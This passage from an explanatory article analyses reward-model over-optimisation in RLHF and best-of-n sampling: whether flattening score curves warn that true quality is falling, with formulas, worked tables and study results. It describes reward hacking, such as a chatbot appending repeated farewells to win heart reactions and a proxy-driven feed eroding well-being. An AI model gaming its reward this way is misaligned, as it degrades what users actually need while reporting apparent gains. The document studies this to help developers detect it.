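No rule that uses only the score and the KL divergence can tell these two cases apart. This supports the claim in *Evaluation Blindness* that the two curves may show no sign of the decline. Real reward models might still have typical flaws that produce a recognisable pattern in the score curve, but experiments would have to establish this, because diminishing returns alone don't imply it.

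### Drawing more answers

Best-of-n shows the same flattening without any training. If the scores of a model's answers to a question follow a normal distribution, the best of two draws scores on average 0.56 standard deviations higher than a single draw. The table extends this calculation to more draws and compares each result with the frontier at the same KL divergence.

| Answers drawn | KL divergence (nats) | Expected best score | Highest attainable at that divergence |
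|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 1.42 | 1.55 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| 32 | 2.50 | 2.07 | 2.23 |

The last two columns are in standard deviations above the starting average. The first doubling adds 0.56 with one extra draw, while the fifth adds 0.30 with sixteen.

The last column uses a simple formula. When scores are normal with standard deviation σ, the highest attainable gain is

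$$R(\varepsilon) - R(0) = \sigma\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$$

Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive the square-root law as a special case of a general result, in which the gain equals λ times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. Under the square-root law, quadrupling the KL budget only doubles the gain. The first nat adds 1.41 standard deviations, the second 0.59 and the third 0.45.

Measured per draw, the gains from best-of-n shrink for any distribution of scores with a finite average. Write F(s) for the probability that one answer scores below s. The gain from adding one more draw to n draws is

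$$\int F(s)^n\,\big(1-F(s)\big)\,ds$$

$F(s)$ is never more than 1, so $F(s)^n$ cannot grow with $n$, and neither can the gain from one more draw. A new answer helps only if it beats all the earlier ones, which becomes less likely with every draw.

The gains need not shrink when measured per doubling of the number of draws. If the scores follow an exponential distribution, which has a longer upper tail than a normal one, successive doublings from one draw to 32 add 0.50, 0.58, 0.63, 0.66 and 0.68 standard deviations. The gains can grow much faster if only one answer in a thousand succeeds and the rest score zero, as might happen with a difficult proof. Each doubling then nearly doubles the chance of success until success becomes likely. In both cases, the gains shrink if the developer counts single draws instead of doublings.

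### Flattening without any decline

It remains to ask what happens to quality while the score flattens. Suppose that score and quality are jointly normal with a positive correlation ρ. This means that a plot of quality against score over many answers would form an oval cloud around a rising straight line. The expected quality of an answer with score s is then

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = \mu_q + \rho\,\frac{\sigma_q}{\sigma_s}\,(s - \mu_s)$$

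where the μ's are the averages and the σ's the standard deviations. Selecting a higher score therefore raises expected quality by a fixed fraction of the increase. With a correlation of 0.5, the best of two answers is better than average by 0.28 standard deviations of quality, and the best of 32 by 1.03. Quality flattens in proportion to the score and never falls, however many answers the developer draws.

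Gao and colleagues worked out a version of this in which the score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise. The fraction of each score gain that is real equals the variance of quality divided by the sum of the variances of quality and noise. If the two variances are equal, half of every gain is real. The score overstates the total improvement by a growing amount, but optimising it still raises quality. Quality eventually fell in their experiment, so they concluded that this kind of noise could not be the whole explanation.

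In the normal case, the flattening comes entirely from search. High-scoring answers are rare under the starting model, and each further improvement requires a rarer one. Readers are not satiated, and the reward model has not become less accurate. A developer who treated flattening as a warning sign would stop even though nothing had gone wrong. The gain ratio would be a better sign, because it stays at $\rho\,\sigma_q/\sigma_s$ from the second draw onwards if the developer measures quality on the scale on which the relation is linear.

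The conclusion depends on the relation staying linear among the highest scores, where there is usually the least data. In the example with three kinds of answer, score and quality disagree on only 0.1% of the starting model's output, but that is enough to reverse the effect of optimisation.

### Why a training run may look different

The concavity proof applies to the best attainable score, which reinforcement learning usually doesn't reach. Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated the frontier for two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and giving safe answers to harmful requests. They did this without any training, using only the starting model's answers and their scores. They drew 10,000 answers per question, though about 1,000 were enough.

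Best-of-n came close to the frontier for every n tested, up to 10,000. Three common training methods, PPO, GRPO and DPO, fell well below it at every KL divergence tested, even after an extensive search for good settings. PPO and GRPO are reinforcement learning algorithms that use a reward model, while DPO trains directly on people's comparisons instead.

A curve that runs below a concave ceiling can have almost any shape. A model might learn little for a long time, then discover a kind of answer that scores well and improve rapidly. Its gains would grow for a while even though the ceiling was flattening. Gao and colleagues also point out that some changes to a model increase the KL divergence without changing either the score or the quality. A stretch of such changes would flatten the score curve, which would steepen again when useful learning resumed.

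Plotting the score against training steps changes the curve's shape again. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Suppose a run followed this pattern exactly, stayed on the frontier for normal scores, and reached KL divergences of 1, 4 and 9 nats after one, two and three thousand steps. Its gain in score, which is proportional to the square root of the divergence, would be 1.41, 2.83 and 4.24 standard deviations. The score would therefore rise in a straight line when plotted against steps, even though it would flatten throughout when plotted against KL divergence.

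That straight line would trigger the steady-rise sign even if the reward model were perfect, while plotting the same run against KL divergence would trigger the flattening sign. Because the developer can use either axis, the two signs can lead to opposite decisions about the same run.

Training settings can also make the score flatten when it is plotted against training steps. With a KL penalty, the score levels off when the penalty balances the remaining gains. Many developers also reduce the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, as training proceeds. Later steps then change the model less, and the score rises more slowly for that reason alone.

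## What experiments show about score and rated quality

Experiments can test whether real score curves give any warning of over-optimisation, and Gao and colleagues made the first detailed measurements. Their gold-model experiment used a language model with 1.2 billion parameters. They shifted the score and the gold score so that the starting model averaged zero on both, and plotted their results against d, the square root of the KL divergence.

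### Two formulas for quality

The gold score, which stands in for rated quality, rose and then fell under both methods of optimisation. Two short formulas fitted the curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how quickly the gains shrink. The team found the formulas by trying several candidates rather than deriving them from theory. However, the best-of-n formula, which they chose using at most 1,000 draws per question, also successfully predicted results for up to 60,000 draws.

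Differentiating each formula gives the marginal gain in quality per unit of d:

$$R'_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = \alpha - 2\beta d \qquad R'_{\text{RL}}(d) = \alpha - \beta - \beta \log d$$

Both gains shrink as d grows. Quality peaks where the gain reaches zero, at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-n and $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/2β as the maximum gold score, which is α²/4β.) The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so the team doubted that it holds very close to the starting model.

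Suppose α is 1, β is 0.25, and the score rises by 1.2 for each unit of d. The table shows best-of-n under these invented values.

| Step in d | KL divergence at the end (nats) | Answers drawn, roughly | Gain in quality | Gain in score | Gain ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1.00 | 6 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 2.25 | 25 | 0.19 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
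| 1.5 to 2 | 4.00 | 150 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 2 to 2.5 | 6.25 | 1,400 | −0.06 | 0.60 | −0.10 |

Quality rises more slowly for four steps before it falls. The slope of any smooth curve that rises and then falls must shrink to zero before it turns negative, so this slowdown doesn't depend on Gossen's law. It is hard for a developer to see, because it appears in the quality column, which an ordinary training run doesn't record, while the score column stays at 0.60 throughout. The gain ratio does fall early, but calculating it also requires the quality column.

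The formulas also show how much of the gain is lost by stopping at the wrong time. Let u be the distance travelled as a fraction of the distance to the peak. The share of the maximum gain is then u(2 − u) for best-of-n and u(1 − log u) for reinforcement learning, whatever α and β are. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. A run that stops after half the ideal number of steps therefore gets about 85% of the possible gain. One that continues for twice the ideal number keeps 61%, and at 2.7 times the ideal number the answers are no better than at the start. Because stopping somewhat early loses little of the gain, even a warning sign that tends to appear too soon could be useful, provided that it doesn't appear near the beginning of every run.

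### The score keeps rising

Gao and colleagues tried to fit the score in the same way, but the fits were poor. For best-of-n, the score plotted against d was almost straight but curved slightly downwards, so a linear formula didn't fit well. When they used the quality formulas for the score, β came out much lower than for the gold score. Fits to the early part of a curve also underestimated the score at larger d. Under both methods, the score eventually grew roughly linearly with d.

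This is poor evidence that a flattening score warns of over-optimisation. The score flattened slightly early on, but then rose faster than that suggested, at distances where quality was levelling off or falling. A developer who waited for the score to flatten against training steps could wait until well after quality had peaked. Plotted against KL divergence, the score would flatten from the start, as square-root growth always does.

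A straight-line rise in the score against d doesn't by itself distinguish a failing reward model from a good one. The score kept rising steadily while quality fell, which makes a steady rise look like the better warning sign, but a perfectly accurate score with a normal distribution would also rise in a straight line if training followed the frontier.

A KL penalty makes the reward-model score harder to interpret. In these experiments, the penalty raised that score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. It also made training settle earlier, much as early stopping would. The score of a penalised run can therefore level off before, at or after the peak in quality, depending on the penalty's weight.

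The position of the peak depended much more on the reward model than on the language model. Larger reward models had a lower β, so quality peaked later and higher. Replacing the 1.2-billion-parameter language model with one of 6 billion barely changed the KL divergence at which the gold score peaked or the gap between score and gold score.

All these curves are averages over many questions, and results for a single question can look very different. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a small reward model choosing from ten draws picked "A sponge", which had a score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With 100 draws it picked an answer about a tornado, with a score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000 draws it picked one about a pothole, and the gold score rose to 0.55. The gold model also makes mistakes, since it rated the pothole answer above the correct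 one.

### Why noise slows the gains but does not reverse them

The simplest explanation for the gap between score and quality is independent noise in the score, because selecting for a high score favours answers whose errors happen to raise it. Gao and colleagues call this effect regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

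Noise of this kind makes quality rise more slowly than the score. To see why it doesn't make quality fall, take an answer with score s that might have either a low quality q₁ or a higher quality q₂. If the error is normal with variance τ² and independent of quality, the odds that the answer has the higher quality are

$$\frac{P(q_2 \mid s)}{P(q_1 \mid s)} = \frac{P(q_2)}{P(q_1)}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{(q_2 - q_1)(2s - q_1 - q_2)}{2\tau^2}\right)$$

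Raising the score s always raises these odds, so a higher score makes better quality more likely at every point on the scale, and expected quality keeps rising. If quality is also normally distributed, the gain ratio stays constant, but in the measurements it fell below zero.

The argument depends on extreme errors being very rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers errors with heavy tails, where the probability of larger errors falls more slowly than any exponential. It proves that, under some further conditions, selecting for ever higher scores brings average quality back to its starting level. If quality and error are independent and both have light tails, optimisation can instead raise quality without limit, provided quality has no upper limit.

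Rare scoring errors can make the top-scoring answer worse as the number of candidates grows. Suppose a score is accurate except that one answer in 10,000, chosen at random, gets a bonus of 100 points. A sample of 100 answers will rarely include one with the bonus, so its top-scoring answer will usually be about 2.5 standard deviations better than average. A sample of 100,000 will include about ten answers with the bonus, and one of these will almost certainly score highest. Because the bonus is random, that answer will be only about as good as the best of ten, which is 1.5 standard deviations above average.

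Independent noise in the score can't make the selected answers worse than the starting average. A better answer needs a smaller upward error to reach any given score, so selecting by score never favours worse answers. Quality can fall below the starting average only if the errors are related to what the answers contain.

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in practice by using the open reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, which suggests that the model's errors are light-tailed too. If that holds for other reward models, errors that are independent of quality are an unlikely cause of the falls in quality. Kwa and colleagues thought real errors probably aren't independent of quality anyway.

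Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to the reward model's failures on answers unlike those in its training data. For example, a reward model may keep rewarding length after longer answers have stopped being better. In their reading, noise explains the difference between the slope of the score and α, and these failures explain most of β.

### Other curve shapes

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* reports an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) of methods that select among finished answers. Depending on the conditions, quality under an imperfect score can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the beginning, or fall and then improve. If quality falls from the beginning, no slowdown precedes the decline to warn the developer, and a developer who stops at the first decline will stop too soon if quality would later have improved.

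The rise and fall also appears outside Gao and colleagues' experiments. *RePO* (2025) found it in a method that trains directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. A version of the reinforcement learning formula fitted the results well, using win rates judged by GPT-4 instead of gold scores and a margin between preferred and rejected answers instead of d.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) offers a warning sign that needs only scores and doesn't rely on flattening. It treats best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answers and the highest-scoring wrong ones. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and that scores are normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 for wrong ones. An answer that scores 1.3 is then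 correct 70% of the time. Because the wrong answers' scores are more spread out, this falls to 45% at a score of 3 and 14% at 4. Drawing more answers therefore raises the chance that the top-scoring one is correct at first, then lowers it.

The paper derives a criterion that estimates this risk from the scores. The criterion uses more than the average score and assumes that correct and wrong answers form separate groups in the distribution of scores. This is how it can estimate the risk despite the earlier result that the score and KL curves can be identical whether quality rises or falls. The paper leaves open what happens when the scores don't form two such groups, or when the wrong answers score higher on average, the case in which a developer would most need a warning.

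### How far a given amount of data can take a model

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curves depend on the number of gold-labelled comparisons used to train each reward model. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. More data helped only beyond that point. The returns to data therefore started near zero and then grew, as with wallpaper, which is of little use until there is enough for the room.

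Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied the question with newer models in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. Their gold model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3, labelled pairs of answers. They trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. For each of 128 new questions, they drew 8,192 answers and applied best-of-n for many values of n. They then recorded the highest average gold score that each reward model reached.

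The peak grew in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. But log M explained 99.0%, so that experiment barely distinguishes log M from √(log M). The larger reward models supported √(log M) more clearly when the labels contained no noise. The pattern also held, somewhat less tightly, when the team added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels.

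The theory behind the formula is a limit on how much any method can gain. It treats the qualities of possible answers as independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. K is the KL budget, and p is the fraction of all possible answers that would suit a given question. However a developer uses the comparisons, the average gain in quality satisfies

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

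The KL part is the square-root law for normal scores. The data part follows in three steps.

1. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit the question at hand.
2. The comparisons give no information about any other answer, so choosing one of the others brings no gain on average.
3. Even a perfect ranking of the 2pM answers would only allow the developer to pick the best of them. The best of m normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean, and allowing for the case in which no answer suits adds the 1.

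Additional comparison data has steeply diminishing returns. If p is 1, the data limit is 3.8σ with 600 comparisons and 5.2σ with 300,000, an improvement of 37% for 500 times as much data. Each tenfold increase in comparisons adds about 2.3 nats to the useful KL budget. A smaller budget leaves some of the possible improvement unused, while a larger one brings no further guaranteed gain and gives the model more room to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

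The limit on the gain levels off once K exceeds the data term, but it never falls. The team proves that a gain close to this limit is achievable, using a reward model that scores each answer at its expected quality given the comparisons. The average score then equals the average quality, so the two level off together. Under these ideal conditions, a flat score means the data can't support further gains, and the answers don't get worse. Quality falls only if the reward model uses its data less well, as real ones do.

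The experiment has several limitations. The team trained no language model and used no human raters. Besides best-of-n, they tried only a reweighting of the sampled answers that imitates ideal reinforcement learning. They increased M by adding questions, at 300 comparisons each, so the effect of more comparisons can't be separated from that of more varied questions. They left two constants free when fitting the curve, so the fit tests how the peak grows with data but not the numerical limit. In the four questions they examined, gold scores had a longer tail on the low side, so they weren't normally distributed.

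### Retraining the reward model

Many developers collect new comparisons as the language model changes, train a new reward model on them and optimise again. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the effect. If k rounds each cover a distance d/k, and if α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

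Splitting the training into rounds adds βd log k. The second round is worth 0.69βd, the third 0.41βd and the fourth 0.29βd.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF. They used a language model with 410 million parameters, reward models with 70 or 160 million, and a gold model with 7 billion. In the first round, the gold score collapsed and became negative at KL divergences beyond about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL divergence. The gap between score and gold score narrowed from round to round, but for most versions of the method the improvement levelled off after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

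These results agree only roughly with the prediction, which assumes that each round continues from the last. The most reliable version kept all the old comparisons but restarted from the original language model each time. Continuing from the previous round's model worked badly, and models that had over-optimised in an early round were hard to repair even with a better reward model. A late warning may therefore have limited use unless the developer has kept an earlier copy of the model.

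Here quality gains shrank from one round to the next while the reward model was becoming more accurate. A developer would therefore be wrong to take slowing across rounds, which is different from slowing within a round, as a sign of over-optimisation.

### Measurements with people

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a gold model can't show when the labels depart from what people want. Studies with people are fewer and cover fewer points on the curve.

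Stiennon and colleagues saw rated quality rise and then fall when they trained a series of summarisers with different weights on the KL penalty and asked people to compare each one's summaries with human-written ones. They used an early version of their reward model, so quality may have kept rising under more optimisation with the final version. In a separate best-of-n test, they also optimised ROUGE, a simple measure of how many words a summary shares with a reference text. With this worse measure, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with any of the reward models.

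Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, studied the beginning of the curve using existing human ratings of summaries, translations and stories. They gave more weight to items with high scores, as light optimisation would, and measured how the average human rating changed. In most tests, the score was one person's rating and quality was the average of the other raters' ratings.

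For small distances $d$, they proved that the gain in quality is approximately $A d + B d^2$. This is the best-of-n formula of Gao and colleagues with A in place of α and −B in place of β. They derived it from a general expansion around the starting point, without assuming that quality will ever fall. A is √2 times the correlation between score and quality times the standard deviation of quality. B measures how the curve starts to bend.

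Human ratings contained enough information to estimate the bend. The team calculated A and B from 30% of the items and predicted the gains on the rest. For summaries at a KL divergence of 0.1, the average gain was 0.215 rating points. The typical prediction error was 0.031 with A alone and 0.017 with both A and B.

Choi and colleagues checked the formula only up to a KL divergence of 0.1 nats, and even best-of-two sampling reaches 0.19. If A were 1 and B were −0.25, extending the formula would put the peak at 4 nats, forty times the largest divergence they tested. They treat a negative B as a sign that gains are starting to slow, and warn against taking it as a forecast of decline. This is strong evidence against using early flattening as a warning, because it applies to quality measured by people, before errors in the score add to the problem.

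Two Meta studies tested optimised models in live products and measured users' behaviour instead of asking for ratings. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model to predict whether users would react to an answer with a heart. It compared three versions of a chatbot, trained with a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on this reward and fixed weights on helpfulness and safety. Heart reactions rose by 9.7% at the middle weight and by 28% at the highest. That is 9.7 percentage points for the first 0.1 of weight and, on average, about 9.2 for each further 0.1, so the gains hardly shrank.

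Meanwhile, the helpfulness reward model's score fell, and it fell further at the higher weight. Some answers ended with repeated farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The reward model that predicted hearts had correctly predicted that people would react with more of them. The mistake was treating hearts as a measure of quality, and growth slowed in neither that model's score nor the reactions. However, three versions are very few for judging the shape of a curve, and the evidence of harm comes partly from another reward model.

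The other study bears more directly on the steady-rise sign. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model for social chat. Before the public launch, human judges preferred each new version to the last in 50.2% to 52.5% of comparisons, while the reward model rated the new version better in 53.6% to 57.6%. After the launch, the reward model's figure on users' prompts was usually between 50% and 65%. It jumped to 70.7% for version 12, the largest apparent improvement. In a week-long test of that version with users, one measure of engagement was flat and the other fell by 2.9%.

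The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning and aims for about 60%. The next three versions stayed within the limit, and engagement rose again. This rule concerns the size of a score gain, so it is closer to the steady-rise sign than to the flattening sign, but it is based on a single failure, and the team chose the threshold after seeing it. The reward model also preferred version 12 in only 43.7% of comparisons on the company's internal prompts, so part of the problem may have been ordinary overfitting to one kind of prompt. The difference between the results on the two sets of prompts was visible before release, without anyone having to judge whether a curve was flattening.

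## When diminishing utility predicts over-optimisation

The experiments show that quality can fall while the score rises, but they don't test whether this is related to diminishing marginal utility. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) gives a formal argument that connects the two. In its model, people value several qualities, improving any of them uses a limited resource, and the score omits at least one.

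### A score that leaves something out

The example is a feed that ranks posts. Utility is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four values can't add up to more than 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and the limited space on the screen. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure than well-being, so the designers score only those two.

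The table follows one possible run, with an invented starting point and equal amounts within each pair of qualities.

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Score | Utility | Gain in utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.00 | 2 | 16.0 | |
| 2 | 6.78 | 4 | 17.6 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 6 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 5.83 | 8 | 19.7 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 5.00 | 10 | 20.0 | 0.3 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 | −0.5 |
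| 7 | 1.00 | 14 | 16.0 | −3.5 |

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every pair of qualities as the score, and each time utility eventually fell below its starting level.

Their Theorem 1 explains the direction of the drift. If optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted quality is at its lowest possible value there. If one were higher, the optimiser could reduce it slightly and use the freed resource to raise a scored quality. That would increase the score, so the state would not be final. The proof doesn't depend on any assumption about marginal utility. It also doesn't show that the final state is bad, because the omitted qualities might matter little or be unable to fall far.

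### How far utility can fall

Theorem 2 gives the condition under which the loss has no limit. Write s for the amounts of all the qualities and U(s) for their utility. C(s) is the resource they use minus the resource available, so a state is affordable when C(s) is zero or less. The condition is that, for every level of utility u, the set

$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{ and } \ U(s) \ge u\}$$

is compact, which means that it includes its own boundary and doesn't extend forever in any direction. In other words, anyone who keeps changing the mix of qualities in one direction will eventually run out of the resource or push utility below u. When this holds, optimising any incomplete score eventually brings utility down to any level one cares to name, provided that an omitted quality can fall far enough. When it doesn't hold, some incomplete score escapes this fate.

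Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example without compactness. Two qualities, x and y, share five units of a resource, utility is x + 2y, and the score counts only y. Moving a unit from x to y loses 1 utility and gains 2, so utility rises however low x gets. If the score counted only x, utility would fall from the first step. Marginal utility is constant in this example, so every unit moved in the same direction changes utility by the same amount. For utility to rise and then fall, the trade has to become less favourable as more units are moved.

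A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the paper, thought Theorem 2 nearly restated its own assumption. In the reviewer's paraphrase, unlimited movement fails to cause unlimited loss only if one can move without limit and not lose without limit. The complaint is fair, so the interesting question is when compactness holds.

Neth raises two further problems. The first concerns the proviso about how far an omitted quality can fall. Suppose that utility is x + y, that $2^x + 2^y$ can't exceed 20, and that neither quality can go below zero. Optimising x alone leads to x = 4.25 and y = 0. The resulting utility of 4.25 is a loss for someone who started with 3 of each quality, but a small gain for someone who started with 2 of each.

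The second problem is that the compactness condition excludes any utility function with a lowest possible value. If utility can't fall below zero, the set of states with utility of at least zero includes every state that meets the resource constraint. That set is unbounded because the condition ignores the minimum amounts, so it isn't compact. A win rate can't fall below 0%, so Theorem 2 doesn't apply to quality measured as a win rate. Converting win rates to log-odds removes the lower limit, so a change of scale can determine whether the theorem applies.

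### Where the law comes in

To find out when compactness holds, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of a quality as its marginal utility divided by its marginal cost:

$$\text{sensitivity of quality } i = \frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i}$$

This is the utility gained per unit of resource spent on that quality. Their Proposition 1 states that three conditions together are enough for compactness:

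1. The sensitivity of each quality never rises as the amount of that quality grows, and it tends to zero.
2. Utility is a sum of separate terms, one for each quality, and so is the cost.
3. The marginal cost of each quality stays above some positive minimum.

The proof considers a change that continues in one direction. If the change stays within the available resources, some qualities must shrink while others grow. The growing qualities add less and less utility per unit of resource, while the shrinking ones lose at least as much per unit as they did at the start. Eventually, each unit of resource moved from the shrinking qualities to the growing ones reduces total utility, and these losses add up without limit.

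Diminishing marginal utility can supply the first condition. If the marginal cost of a quality is constant, sensitivity falls whenever marginal utility does. But rising costs have the same effect, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell mention both possibilities. Their own feed relies entirely on rising costs. One more unit of revenue adds exactly 1 to utility, however much revenue there already is. Its marginal cost is 2s, where s is the amount of revenue, so its sensitivity is 1/(2s), which falls from 0.50 at one unit to 0.07 at seven. (The feed breaks the third condition near zero, but its affordable states all lie within a sphere, so compactness holds anyway.)

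The Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of AI safety research, lists diminishing marginal returns in utility among the conditions for harm, which is a narrower condition than the proposition requires. The NeurIPS reviewer advised rewriting the paper with linear utility. So over-optimisation can occur without diminishing marginal utility. Diminishing marginal utility doesn't guarantee falling sensitivity either. If the marginal utility of a quality halves while its marginal cost falls by three-quarters, its sensitivity doubles.

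Sensitivity also shows where utility peaks. Moving a unit of resource from an omitted quality to a scored one raises utility only while the scored quality has the higher sensitivity. In the feed, utility peaks at five units each, where both sensitivities are 0.1. Comparing the two would give an excellent warning sign, but it requires knowing the sensitivity of a quality the score omits. The scored quality's marginal utility doesn't reveal the peak, since in the feed it is 1 throughout.

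Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose that people keep revising the score so that it always covers the most sensitive qualities. They prove that small enough changes then raise utility, as long as the optimiser wastes no resources. Another NeurIPS reviewer objected that finding the most sensitive qualities requires knowing the true utility function, which a developer could then use as the score.

### Ten units and three curves

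The separability condition rules out complementarity, because if utility is a sum of separate terms, having more of one quality never changes the marginal utility of another. The reviewer who wanted linear utility called this "an incredibly strong assumption".

Three invented examples differ in how two qualities combine to give utility. In each, ten units of effort are split between a scored quality x and an omitted quality y = 10 − x. The score equals x, which starts at 1. If utility is ln x + ln y, each quality contributes separately and has diminishing marginal utility. If it is min(x, y), only the scarcer quality counts, because each is useless without the other, like the two gloves in a pair. If it is x²y, the omitted quality multiplies the value of the scored one, and each extra unit of x is worth more than the last for a given y.

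| Step in x | Gain in score | Gain in ln x + ln(10 − x) | Gain in min(x, 10 − x) | Gain in x²(10 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1 | 0.58 | 1 | 23 |
| 2 to 3 | 1 | 0.27 | 1 | 31 |
| 3 to 4 | 1 | 0.13 | 1 | 33 |
| 4 to 5 | 1 | 0.04 | 1 | 29 |
| 5 to 6 | 1 | −0.04 | −1 | 19 |
| 6 to 7 | 1 | −0.13 | −1 | 3 |
| 7 to 8 | 1 | −0.27 | −1 | −19 |
| 8 to 9 | 1 | −0.58 | −1 | −47 |

With the logarithms, the gains shrink smoothly to a peak at x = 5, and anyone tracking quality would expect the peak. With the minimum, the last step before the peak adds as much quality as the first, and the next step loses the same amount. With x²(10 − x), the gains grow for three steps, and quality peaks at about 6.7. A developer who measured quality during those three steps would conclude that training was becoming more effective.

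Quality falls in all these examples, as the set-up predicts, because putting all ten units into x leaves nothing of y and makes the result worse than the starting point. But we can't tell from the set-up whether quality gains will slow gradually before the fall. The score doesn't help either, because it rises by 1 at every step whatever happens to quality. The flattening sign therefore never appears, and the steady-rise sign appears several steps too early.

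It may seem odd that complementarity between x and y can sharpen the fall, when complementarity usually makes gains grow. When both qualities increase together, it does push gains up. Here y falls by one unit whenever x rises by one, so the curvature of utility is

$$\frac{\partial^2 U}{\partial x^2} - 2\,\frac{\partial^2 U}{\partial x\,\partial y} + \frac{\partial^2 U}{\partial y^2}$$

and the middle term now has a minus sign. Complementarity between a scored quality and an omitted one therefore makes the gains shrink faster. If each quality also obeys the law of diminishing marginal utility, all the terms are negative and the gains can't grow at all. They grow in the last column only because the marginal utility of x rises with x when y is fixed, much as each extra radio was worth more to the foreman. This effect outweighs the loss of y until x reaches 3.3.

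The growth in gains also depends on the scale. Taking the logarithm of x²(10 − x) leaves the peak in the same place, but the gains before the fall become 1.27, 0.68, 0.42, 0.26, 0.14 and 0.02, which looks like ordinary diminishing returns. No smooth change of scale would remove the sharp corner from the minimum, but averaging might. If the corner came at a different value of x for each question, evenly spread from 3 to 7, the average gain would shrink steadily from 1 at x = 3 to zero at x = 5. A curve averaged over many questions could therefore give some warning even if no single question's curve did.

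### Predicting the fall without the law

Neth replaces compactness with a simpler condition called Actual Balance. It holds when some omitted quality starts above its minimum and every feasible state with that quality at its minimum is worse than the starting state. Theorem 1 then implies that full optimisation leaves people worse off than before. All the ten-unit examples meet this condition. It doesn't involve marginal utility and depends only on how states are ranked, so changing the scale of utility can't affect it.

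The condition is general, but it doesn't predict when quality will start to fall. Neth points out that the results concern only the long run and that quality might start falling at once. Predicting that improvement will slow before quality falls requires much more specific assumptions about utility, costs and the path of training.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) finds a similar pattern without any shared resource. It considers a very capable system that chooses among a vast number of possible outcomes, each of which will probably turn out to be unattainable. A safe score would have to identify a huge number of acceptable alternatives, which takes far more information than designers can supply. Optimising too strongly for a score with less information then leads to catastrophe. But the paper also proves that, under a mild condition, even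 very little information is enough for a score that does some good if optimisation is limited.

Here too, some optimisation helps and too much harms, but the argument doesn't rely on diminishing utility. Their main theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, which poorly describes a reward model that generalises from its training data. They extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes, but still assume no generalisation between groups. They are also unsure whether scenarios like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's are easy to avoid.

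### Why diminishing returns make neglect costly

Armstrong (2019), in *When Goodharting is optimal*, argues that diminishing marginal utility explains why people fear over-optimisation. "Goodharting", named after Goodhart's law, means optimising a flawed measure. Armstrong imagines a robot with two possible reward functions, only one of which is correct. One gives a reward of 1 for every turn on the left square, the other gives 1 for every turn on the right square, and the robot assigns the left one a 50.1% probability of being correct.

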